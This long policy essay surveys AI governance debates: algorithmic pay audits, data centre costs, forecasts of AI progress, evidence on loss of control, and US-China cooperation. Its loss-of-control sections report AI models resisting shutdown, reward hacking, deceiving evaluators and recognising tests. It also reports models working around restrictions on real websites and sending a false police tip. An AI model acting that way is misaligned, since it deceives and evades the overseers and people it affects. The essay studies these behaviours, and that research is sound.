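The audit is better evidence of what happened than of why. The drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and those with complaints may have been more likely to join. Uber may also have had more drivers or fewer passengers in 2023, and either would lengthen drivers' waits even if the algorithm stayed the same. The uneven split of fares is easier to attribute to dynamic pricing, because Uber had previously taken the same share of every trip.

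The United States has no equivalent national law on data access. *FairFare* (2025) gathered data there on 76,625 rides from 45 volunteer drivers recruited by labour organisers. Passengers paid $24.71 on average and drivers received $13.60 before tips.

### Who pays for data centres

Unlike Uber drivers, who have a relationship with the company, residents near a data centre may never use the AI it runs. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites an electricity company's finding that data centres create a hundredth as many jobs per unit of power as other industries. The Federation of American Scientists cites a report that at least ten states each lose more than $100 million a year through tax breaks for data centres. Research organisations have therefore begun to question the promised benefits, as in Data & Society's *Myths of AI Data Centers Aren't the Future of American Prosperity*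 (2026).

AI Now Institute's *Economic Development* recommends that officials commission an independent cost-benefit study of a proposed tax break and publish the study at least 90 days before approving the tax break.

ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) replies that forecasts exaggerate how much power data centres will need, because developers file speculative and duplicate requests to join the grid. ITIF, an American technology think tank, would rather make it easier for every project to connect than restrict data centres. But if the forecasts are too high, an electricity company might build power stations that nobody needs and charge other customers for them. ITIF's objection is therefore a good reason to publish better data before approving new data centres or power stations.

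### Agendas from Africa, Asia and Latin America

Governments with less money and fewer specialists face harder versions of these choices. In Okolo (2026), in *Multilateralism*, Chinasa T. Okolo, who works on AI policy at the United Nations and studies African governments, sets out what they should find out before they accept an AI company's offer:

- What will the system cost once the early discounts end and more people use it?
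- Does the contract give anyone access to sensitive data?
- Has similar AI solved the problem in other countries, or created new ones?
- What have governments gained from small language models, compared with a large national one?

Okolo's example of a bad contract is a partnership that would give the United States access to sensitive Kenyan health data for decades. She also points out that databases of AI incidents contain little context from outside Western countries. She wants governments to work with universities and civil society to fill this gap, and to compare their experiences directly instead of relying on companies. She is especially wary of Meta, which has helped draft national AI strategies in Africa, including Nigeria's.

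If governments follow Okolo's advice, a clinic with no doctor might have to wait for an imperfect but helpful commercial system while officials study the contract. But she doesn't oppose all such partnerships, and a short agreement that lets the government keep its data and leave cheaply would avoid much of the danger.

The interview is part of a series on the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026. The AI Now Institute produced the series with India's Aapti Institute and The Maybe. Other contributors include the Brazilian media scholar Rafael Grohmann on sovereignty, the Indian activist Nikhil Dey on accountability, and Joan Kinyua, who leads an association of Kenyan data labellers, on "human capital". Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) describe how the focus of successive AI summits moved from safety to action and then to impact.

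*Beyond Impact Lingo* (Deshmukh and Samdub, 2026) warns that the plans companies prefer can be presented in the language of public benefit. One example is "sovereignty", which Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* argues is mere marketing when a government builds essential services on a private system it can't audit. Astha Kapoor and Tim Davies, who run a symposium on public participation in AI, similarly think "democratisation" has to give people power as well as access.

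### What American states worry about

Researchers' priorities don't always reach governments. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, compared reports from 18 American states' AI committees with a database of risks from 65 research documents. The table shows how many committee reports and how many research documents mention each risk.

| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
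|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| AI that works worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| More inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI that pursues its own goals against people's | 48% | 0% |

The committees paid attention to bias but largely ignored corporate power and loss of control. Not all of these differences are statistically reliable, because there are so few reports. The research documents were also written to classify risks, so they mention more of them. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025, and some states have changed direction since. Illinois's committee reported in 2024, two years before the state passed its law on catastrophic risks.

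The choice of contributors may help explain the gap, since companies have little reason to suggest that their own power is a problem. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry and only three from civic groups.

### Whether fear of extinction is a distraction

Brennan and her co-authors argue that warnings of extinction have helped the companies they are supposed to restrain. Such warnings make AI seem all-powerful, which attracts investment and encourages governments to race China to develop it. They also reduce the debate to whether AI should go faster or slower, and lead people to treat engineers as the experts on subjects that nurses or teachers know better. Other critics add that work on speculative dangers takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is harming now.

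The evidence on attention goes against the claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different descriptions of AI's risks. Dramatic warnings did not reduce their concern about present problems such as bias and misinformation, and that concern remained high. The state reports also fit this finding, because they never mentioned fear of AI with its own goals, so that fear can't have displaced discussion of corporate power in them.

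Even if people can worry about both extreme risks and present harms, the two could still compete for funding. It is hard to know what donors who fund work on extreme risks would otherwise support. Open Philanthropy chose such work because it was looking for problems that affect huge numbers of people, so it might not have paid for audits of ride-hailing apps instead. Extreme risks more plausibly compete with present harms for legislators' time, although most state AI laws still deal with present harms.

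Extinction warnings can help or hurt AI companies, depending on the policy. They help Anthropic argue for export controls that slow its Chinese competitors. They also strengthen the case for outside audits and limits on capability, which could cost the company a great deal.

Company funding can affect research priorities even if nobody exaggerates a danger, as the gaps in Anthropic's economics fund suggest. The Ada Lovelace Institute stays independent of industry so that it can choose its own subjects. This independence matters most for research on corporate power, which companies have the least reason to fund.

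### Two groups of researchers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far researchers on AI safety have separated from those on AI ethics, which covers much of the work on present harms. They selected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords to label each as safety, ethics or mixed, and labelled researchers based on their papers. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this share would have been about half if they had chosen collaborators without regard to field.

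The division is probably less sharp than reported. About 51% of these authors were labeled mixed because their work covered both subjects, and the published percentages are consistent with each other only if the calculation excluded these mixed authors or assigned each to one side.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. They conclude that contact between the two sides depends on a few people. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration has little to do with the division. Stronger evidence of the division is that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

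The separation between safety and ethics research may make both sides' work worse. It doesn't show that one side deprives the other of resources, and the sample contains almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller report that some engineers find calls for justice too vague to build into a system, while critics of safety research think it treats a question about whose values matter as a purely technical one. Roytburg and Miller suggest shared tests that check both a model's fairness and its resistance to jailbreaks, and conferences where both sides review papers.

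### Measures that could serve both

Some critics of extinction warnings already see common ground. In September 2026 the AI Now Institute's co-director, Amba Kak, said that recent news about AI safety had opened a "policy window". Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates real safety concerns from what the institute calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims", and recommends established methods of risk assessment. Brennan and her co-authors also object to companies evaluating themselves, the main weakness of the audits that Illinois will require.

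Independent auditors could test whether the same model helps people with weapons and whether it discriminates. Whistleblower protection could cover engineers who find a backdoor as well as those who find that a pay algorithm underpays women. AI Now's data centre database could also help treaty inspectors, because public records show the locations of only a few AI chips.

A measure helps both groups only if it is broad enough. Illinois's law covers only catastrophic risks from frontier models, so it would not help Uber's drivers, who used a general right to their own data to learn how the algorithm affected them. American legislators could create a similar right and require companies to report discrimination and unsafe advice as well as catastrophes.

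Other measures would force a choice between priorities. Someone who fears engineered viruses may want very few companies to have the most capable models, while someone who fears corporate power may want many more to have them. Secrecy that protects a model from thieves can also hide its faults from the people it affects.

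## How fast AI will change things, how dangerous it is, and how much evidence policy needs

People who want very few companies to have the most capable models usually expect AI to advance quickly and to be hard to control, while those who want many more companies to have them usually doubt at least one of those claims. Both claims are partly factual, so evidence can change people's minds. Where evidence is limited, the two groups also disagree about whether governments should act before it improves.

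### How fast AI is changing things

Barnett and Scher, Forethought and Amodei all plan for AI that could outperform people at most mental work within years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, and Furman forecasts a modest rise in productivity growth.

These forecasts combine claims about capability (what models can do), adoption (how much people use them) and AI R&D automation. Rapid progress in one doesn't guarantee rapid progress in the others.

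AI models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of their abilities, are rising quickly. But these scores exaggerate how well models do real jobs, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for them, and many benchmarks compare new models with older ones instead of with people. Epoch AI therefore gave models some of its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees. The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

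In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for plans to have AI systems check other AI systems.

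Both sides can find support in these results. No model could replace an Epoch employee, but if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points from one version of Fable to the next. The test covers only one small research organisation, and a model that falls short of the standard may still save its user a lot of time.

Evidence on adoption so far favours the view that AI will change things slowly. Federal Reserve economists found in mid-2026 that most companies used AI lightly or not at all. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that safety concerns will delay the adoption of sufficiently advanced AI for decades. Current usage figures can't settle that dispute, because they reflect how organisations respond to weaker systems.

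### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Google DeepMind has given two accounts of the automation of AI research and development (R&D) that seem to conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, though AI was automating some components while people remained involved. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

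Much of the conflict comes from the accounts' different definitions of self-improvement. In the interview, the term covers AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as claiming that this process runs on its own. The October report considered whether the whole research process had become significantly faster, which is a harder test to pass.

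AI now writes over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from roughly 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. A simple example shows how AI could write so much code without speeding up research much. Suppose coding takes up 20% of a research project, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes:

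80% + (20% ÷ 10) = 82% of the original time

The whole project goes about 1.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only 1.25 times as fast, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for chips and interpret results.

Kavukcuoglu also said self-improvement had sped up the launch schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they weren't four successive improvements in capability.

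The October report is better evidence because it assessed a defined claim. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. But Google was assessing itself, and the coding figures stop in September, so AI could have begun to speed up Google's research since then.

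Outside experts also interpret the same facts differently. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. Some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Measuring how much code AI writes can't settle the disagreement, since both views predict that the amount will grow.

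### What the two camps agree on

*AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*, written by separate groups, both came out in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which progress accelerates dramatically once AI automates AI research. That November, members of both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a CSET workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

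The statement defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups expect AI to remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if companies built and deployed it within the next decade, its effects wouldn't be normal at all.

They agreed that AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also expected AI to be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast already looks doubtful, since OpenAI's Pachocki describes a model that has begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

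Both groups also want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and no autonomous AI control of critical systems. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with people's values and expectations. They also think rapid progress kept secret inside a company would be dangerous.

Their main remaining disagreement is about what limits progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI will need feedback from real-world use, which takes time, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* argues that automated research could overcome most obstacles. In *Asterisk*, its authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than each had given in April. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded that their thesis was more likely to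 be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

The two groups said they were developing measures to distinguish their views before either future arrives. The evidence so far suggests what those measures might track.

| Claim | What would favour the faster view | What would favour the slower view |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Models meet Epoch's employee standard on most tasks, including planning research | Benchmark scores keep rising, but models keep failing the same research tasks |
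| Adoption | Hospitals, banks and power companies let AI act without a person checking | People use AI widely, but mostly for work they can easily check |
| AI R&D automation | With the same compute, each gain in capability takes less and less time | AI writes nearly all the code, but capability rises no faster than before |

### The evidence on loss of control

Researchers who agree about how fast AI will change things can still disagree about how dangerous it is. Barnett and Scher give priority to preventing human extinction, which the AI Now Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor consider a much less pressing danger. Forethought's work on coups matters whether or not extinction is a pressing danger.

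Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) wrote the most careful recent review of the evidence, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. From published threat models, they identified eight properties that could contribute to AI systems actively escaping human control. They then chose 19 studies of those properties and assessed whether each measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would apply outside the experiment.

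Three of the researchers separately scored each study as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient on each of the three tests, and settled differences by majority vote. They counted a study with any insufficient score as speculative. Otherwise, they used its findings to rate a property as plausible or implausible, weakly so if most scores were cautionary and highly so if most were reasonable. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments.

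| Property | Assessments for and against | Overall rating | Strictest to most lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that works in training but not elsewhere) | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
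| Persuasion | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores success) | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (using knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
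| Strategic deception (causing false beliefs to achieve an aim) | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence. It doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely, and the review gives no probability for it. The review also doesn't combine the eight ratings into one, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact.

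The studies' main weakness is their artificial situations. One tested 16 models in crises where they faced being shut down, and the models sometimes took harmful action to prevent it. But the scenario left harmful action as the only way for a model to protect its goal, so the model may have been solving the problem it was given. In another study, models trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at rewrote their own reward function less than 1% of the time, but further training to discourage such behaviour didn't eliminate it.

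Uuk and colleagues' review searched for studies up to August 2025, and the models in them are now old. Their age matters most for situational awareness, because Claude 4.6 has since recognised Apollo Research's tests too often for the results to be reliable. The reviewers warn that a model may recognise a test only because its training data included similar material, which matters for a theory of machine self-knowledge but doesn't make the test any more reliable.

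The first two authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and the review favoured influential studies, which are more likely to report striking results. Both might have pushed the ratings up, so the moderate conclusion is more credible as a check on alarming claims than as reassurance.

The review supports several kinds of further research:

- tests of deceptive behaviour in realistic conditions, which give clearer results than asking models about themselves
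- better measures of situational awareness, the only property for which the direction of the evidence depends on how strictly people score it
- studies of how the properties combine, since a model may need situational awareness to deceive its evaluators reliably
- monitoring and incident reports from systems in use, and evaluations by independent testers

Some of this work would be useful even to people who doubt that AI could escape control, because criminals could also exploit models that are good at persuasion or at copying themselves. But no responsible scientist would let a model try to spread across the internet as a test, so researchers may never get strong evidence about the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions.

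### What real incidents add

Incidents outside the laboratory can provide some of that realism. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

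These actions show that models can exceed their instructions on systems that were not built for testing, and that supervision can be slow. According to Fortune, the Philadelphia police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

They don't show that Claude was trying to gain power or would have resisted correction, since a badly supervised program can cause the same harm without any such aim. To estimate how common the behaviour is, researchers would also need to know how many tasks the models completed without trouble.

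Such incidents should therefore change estimates of catastrophe, but only modestly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that current methods produce models that would resist human control. If incidents like these are 90% likely in that case, and 60% likely if models are merely unreliable, the estimate should rise to:

(5% × 90%) ÷ (5% × 90% + 95% × 60%) ≈ 7%

If a model hid its actions from monitors for many weeks, or copied itself to keep running after a shutdown, that would justify a much higher estimate of how dangerous AI is. Years of widespread, well-monitored use without such incidents would justify a much lower one.

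Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how the company cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Capable models can evidently get worse in these respects, which counts against the idea that ordinary product development will automatically fix such problems. But the tests did find the problems, and the company acted on the results at some commercial cost. The case doesn't show whether such tests would catch a model that recognised it was being tested.

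### How much evidence to require

People who agree on all these facts may still disagree about how a government should respond. AEI and Partnership on AI want experience to come before detailed rules, while Barnett and Scher would prepare to halt AI without waiting for proof of danger. The AI Now Institute also wants evidence first, but evidence that data centres bring the promised benefits.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 paper in *Science* by Bommasani and colleagues, argues that scientific understanding should guide policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. It favours measures such as testing before release, more transparency from companies, and protection for outside researchers who examine AI systems in good faith.

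In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is irreplaceable, but warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own products, so a government that waits for proof may need data that companies don't have to publish. Casper and his co-authors propose 15 regulatory goals that would help governments identify and study risks.

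The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, because both recommend that governments require information early. They differ mainly in emphasis. Bommasani and colleagues want to keep hype out of policy, while Casper and colleagues worry more about demands for proof that serve as an excuse for delay.

Regulating AI too early and regulating it too late both carry risks. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Collingridge dilemma, from a 1980 book by David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course but don't know its effects, and by the time they do know, its course is hard to change. But early rules can write mistaken assumptions into law, protect established companies or respond to whichever danger has had the most publicity.

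### When waiting is worth it

A simple example shows how these costs compare. All the figures are assumptions chosen for illustration.

- There is a 10% chance that a particular danger is real.
- If it is real, it causes $100 billion of harm a year, about the value Righetti put on the extra deaths in his scenario.
- A rule against it costs $4 billion a year and prevents 60% of the harm.
- After one year, a study shows for certain whether the danger is real.

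During the year of the study, the expected costs in billions of dollars are:

- with the rule: 4 + 10% × 40 = 8
- without it: 10% × 100 = 10

Acting has the lower expected loss, even though the danger is probably not real. This reverses when the chance of danger falls below 4 ÷ 60, or about 6.7%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% would therefore act and someone who puts it at 5% would not, although both think the danger unlikely.

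After the study, a government that can still choose will keep or adopt the rule only if the danger is real. The table shows total expected costs over ten years, without discounting later years.

| Policy | Expected cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Act now, and repeal the rule if the study finds no danger | $47.6 billion |
| Wait a year, then adopt the rule only if the danger is real | $49.6 billion |
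| Act now with a rule that nobody can repeal for ten years | $80 billion |
| Wait a year, but by then the rule prevents only 20% of the harm | $85.6 billion |
| Never act | $100 billion |

Delaying a rule is worthwhile when the rule would be hard to undo and the study will soon produce an answer, but harmful when the danger becomes harder to control in the meantime. A reversible rule and a short wait differ little here, so reasonable governments could choose either.

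The assumption most likely to be wrong is that a study will settle the matter in a year. If it never does, keeping the rule for ten years costs $80 billion and waiting for ten years costs $100 billion. A study that did give the answer would reduce the lowest available cost from $80 billion to $47.6 billion, so it would be worth up to about $32 billion. Duties to report incidents and share test results often make such a study possible and could easily cost far less than that, which is the strongest reason for both sides to support them.

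The example leaves out catastrophes that no later policy could repair. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility would weigh it much more heavily than any sum of money, and might act on a much smaller probability. But they would still need to show that the proposed rule reduces the danger, because otherwise the same reasoning could justify almost any measure.

Governments can reverse some measures much more easily than others. The US government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, so even a serious mistake would have been temporary. Publishing a dangerous model's weights cannot be undone, which makes another month of testing beforehand much easier to justify.

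## Whether rivals can cooperate and who should hold control

An extra month of testing puts a developer at a greater disadvantage if its rivals keep working during that month. Someone who expects rivals to keep an agreement will therefore support more caution than someone who expects them to cheat. A separate dispute is about how many people should control powerful AI.

### A game between two states

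Suppose each of two states can either restrain its most dangerous AI projects or race ahead. The numbers here are assumptions. If both show restraint, each gets 6 points. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 4.

Racing can also cause a disaster in which both states lose 10 points. The chance is zero if neither races, 10% if one does and 15% if both do, so the second racer adds less danger than the first. The table shows a state's expected points after allowing for this risk.

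| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 6 | −1 |
| **Race** | 8 | 2.5 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 2.5, although both would prefer 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that the states agree to restrain, and that inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a secret project early enough for the other state to start racing too. A state that cheats an honest rival can expect:

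50% × 8 + 50% × 2.5 = 5.25

That is less than the 6 points it would get by complying. But complying is still a mistake if the rival is cheating, so the best choice depends on *p*, the chance that the rival complies:

- comply: 6p + 0.75(1 − p)
- cheat: 5.25p + 2.5(1 − p)

Complying is better once the level of trust, *p*, exceeds 70%. The next table shows how this minimum changes with different inspections, and for states that think a disaster would be four times as bad for them.

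| Cost of a disaster | No inspections | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Complying is never better | 70% | 11% |
| 40 points | 67% | 18% | 3% |

Better verification and greater fear both reduce the trust that an agreement needs, and moderate amounts of each work well together. But both states have to share the fear. Without inspections, a state that puts the harm at 10 points will race whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts it at 40 then does better by racing too.

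The result also depends on how bad a government thinks it would be to fall behind a rival. If it rates that outcome 40 points worse than the first table assumes, the 11% in the top row rises to 60%. Two officials could therefore agree about the inspectors and the danger but disagree about whether to sign.

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears the argument that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. In the game, saying that China won't slow down means claiming that *p* is low. Thompson found that many people who made this argument had first told him they weren't experts on China.

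### Agreements between companies

Companies face a similar dilemma. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his own specialised programming within a year. Liu writes that if he slowed down his work, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he has to join the race.

Companies in the same country, unlike rival states, have a government that can punish them for cheating. A 50% chance of a 10-point fine for racing would make complying the better choice for a company, whatever its rival did. Actual fines, such as those in Illinois, are much too small to have this effect.

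Company leaders at least say they want limits. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" won rare agreement from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. But supporting limits in public requires little sacrifice until a limit forces one of them to delay a product.

### How much fear the United States and China share

American and Chinese specialists agreed on technical priorities in the Singapore Consensus, but they spoke only for themselves. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, carries more political weight. In November, Qing Yuan (2026) warned there that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (on the practical challenges of global AI governance), adds that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that people did not expect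 and might even threaten human survival, and that no country could manage such risks alone.

Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the warning on the journal's website 11 days later, so it was probably not an editor's oversight. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may see it as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy, and it contains no call for slower development. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

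Chinese officials also distrust the people who issue such warnings. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that in September Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. That suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants both to slow AI and to keep export controls on China. Qing Yuan blames these controls for a loss of trust that has stalled work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

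*Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) argues that Americans need to make China "properly scared" of AI. The game supports this aim, but a warning from an American rival may not achieve it. Chinese scientists and incidents in China would probably be more convincing. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same dangers.

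### What the two governments have agreed

In June the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). China and the US have since taken some smaller steps. At a summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

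In November Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead. The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to chips that week.

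Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work. It would also be hard to verify, because nobody outside an army can see whether an officer considered a strike before approving it or just pressed a button when the software prompted it. The agreement could still hold if each side fears its own machines starting a war, but it is weak evidence about whether either would give up an advantage.

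### Lessons from arms control

Arms control has worked better with inspections than without them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding its weapons programme. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from each country watched the other. Those inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

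These cases fit the game, but they don't prove that inspections explain the different outcomes. The missile treaty was also easier to verify, because missiles are large, while a biological weapons laboratory can look like any other laboratory. A ban on very large training runs resembles the missile treaty in this respect, while a ban on research into algorithms looks more like the biological weapons treaty.

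Rivals can sometimes help each other without inspections. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons couldn't go off by mistake, whatever else the Soviet government did.

### What rivals can share at low risk

That example comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They consider four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. Joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor. They then assess four areas of work for these dangers.

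| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn how a data centre protects itself |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country promotes standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build dangerous systems |
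| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking ability | Testers reveal weak points in their own country's networks |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols easier to share than the other two areas they consider. Much verification only confirms what a developer has already declared, so it need not reveal to a rival how to build better AI. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory, limits what observers can learn by allowing only approved sensors with an agreed resolution. Rivals could make it harder to plant backdoors in verification tools by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

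Within each area, too, some kinds of cooperation are riskier than others. Countries could safely compare tests for false or biased answers, for example, but sharing a method for drawing out a model's most dangerous behaviour might also make the rival's models more capable. This difference matters for current talks, since ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that Bessent hoped to exchange norms for testing models. Sharing an outline of what each country tests would reveal much less than sharing the tests themselves.

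Bucknall and colleagues compare risks and leave the benefits to later research, so the safest projects may not be the most useful. Qing Yuan suggests starting with subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. These could build trust, but they wouldn't help either country find a secret training run. A better first project might be a common format for reporting software flaws. Flaws in widely used open-source models hurt companies in dozens of countries this year, and Qing Yuan complains that countries' different disclosure rules delayed the response. A common format would fit Bucknall and colleagues' low-risk category and give the new incident channel a practical use.

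Unofficial talks can prepare such projects. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS (2026). The best test of official cooperation will be whether one government shares embarrassing information with the other after a serious incident.

### Fewer hands or more

The main argument for concentrating control of the most capable AI is that a small number of organisations is less likely to have a failure and easier to oversee. Suppose that every organisation with a dangerous model has a 1% chance each year of misusing it or having it stolen. With three such organisations, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 3%. With 300, it is about 95%. A regulator can also send staff to watch three companies closely, but not 300.

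The calculation's weakness, though, is that it counts every failure equally. A criminal who misuses one of 300 similar models faces banks and police forces that have equally good models. If one of only three organisations abuses its position, very few others may be able to resist it, and a government with exclusive control could use AI to stay in power. Concentration also creates single points of failure. In June, for example, one government order cut off every user of two Anthropic models.

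Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, fears that a few technology companies will control most resources and everyone else will have only weak AI. He wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap, and he particularly doesn't want Anthropic to control it. Qing Yuan makes a similar complaint about countries, citing World Bank figures that put 87% of large models in a few developed countries.

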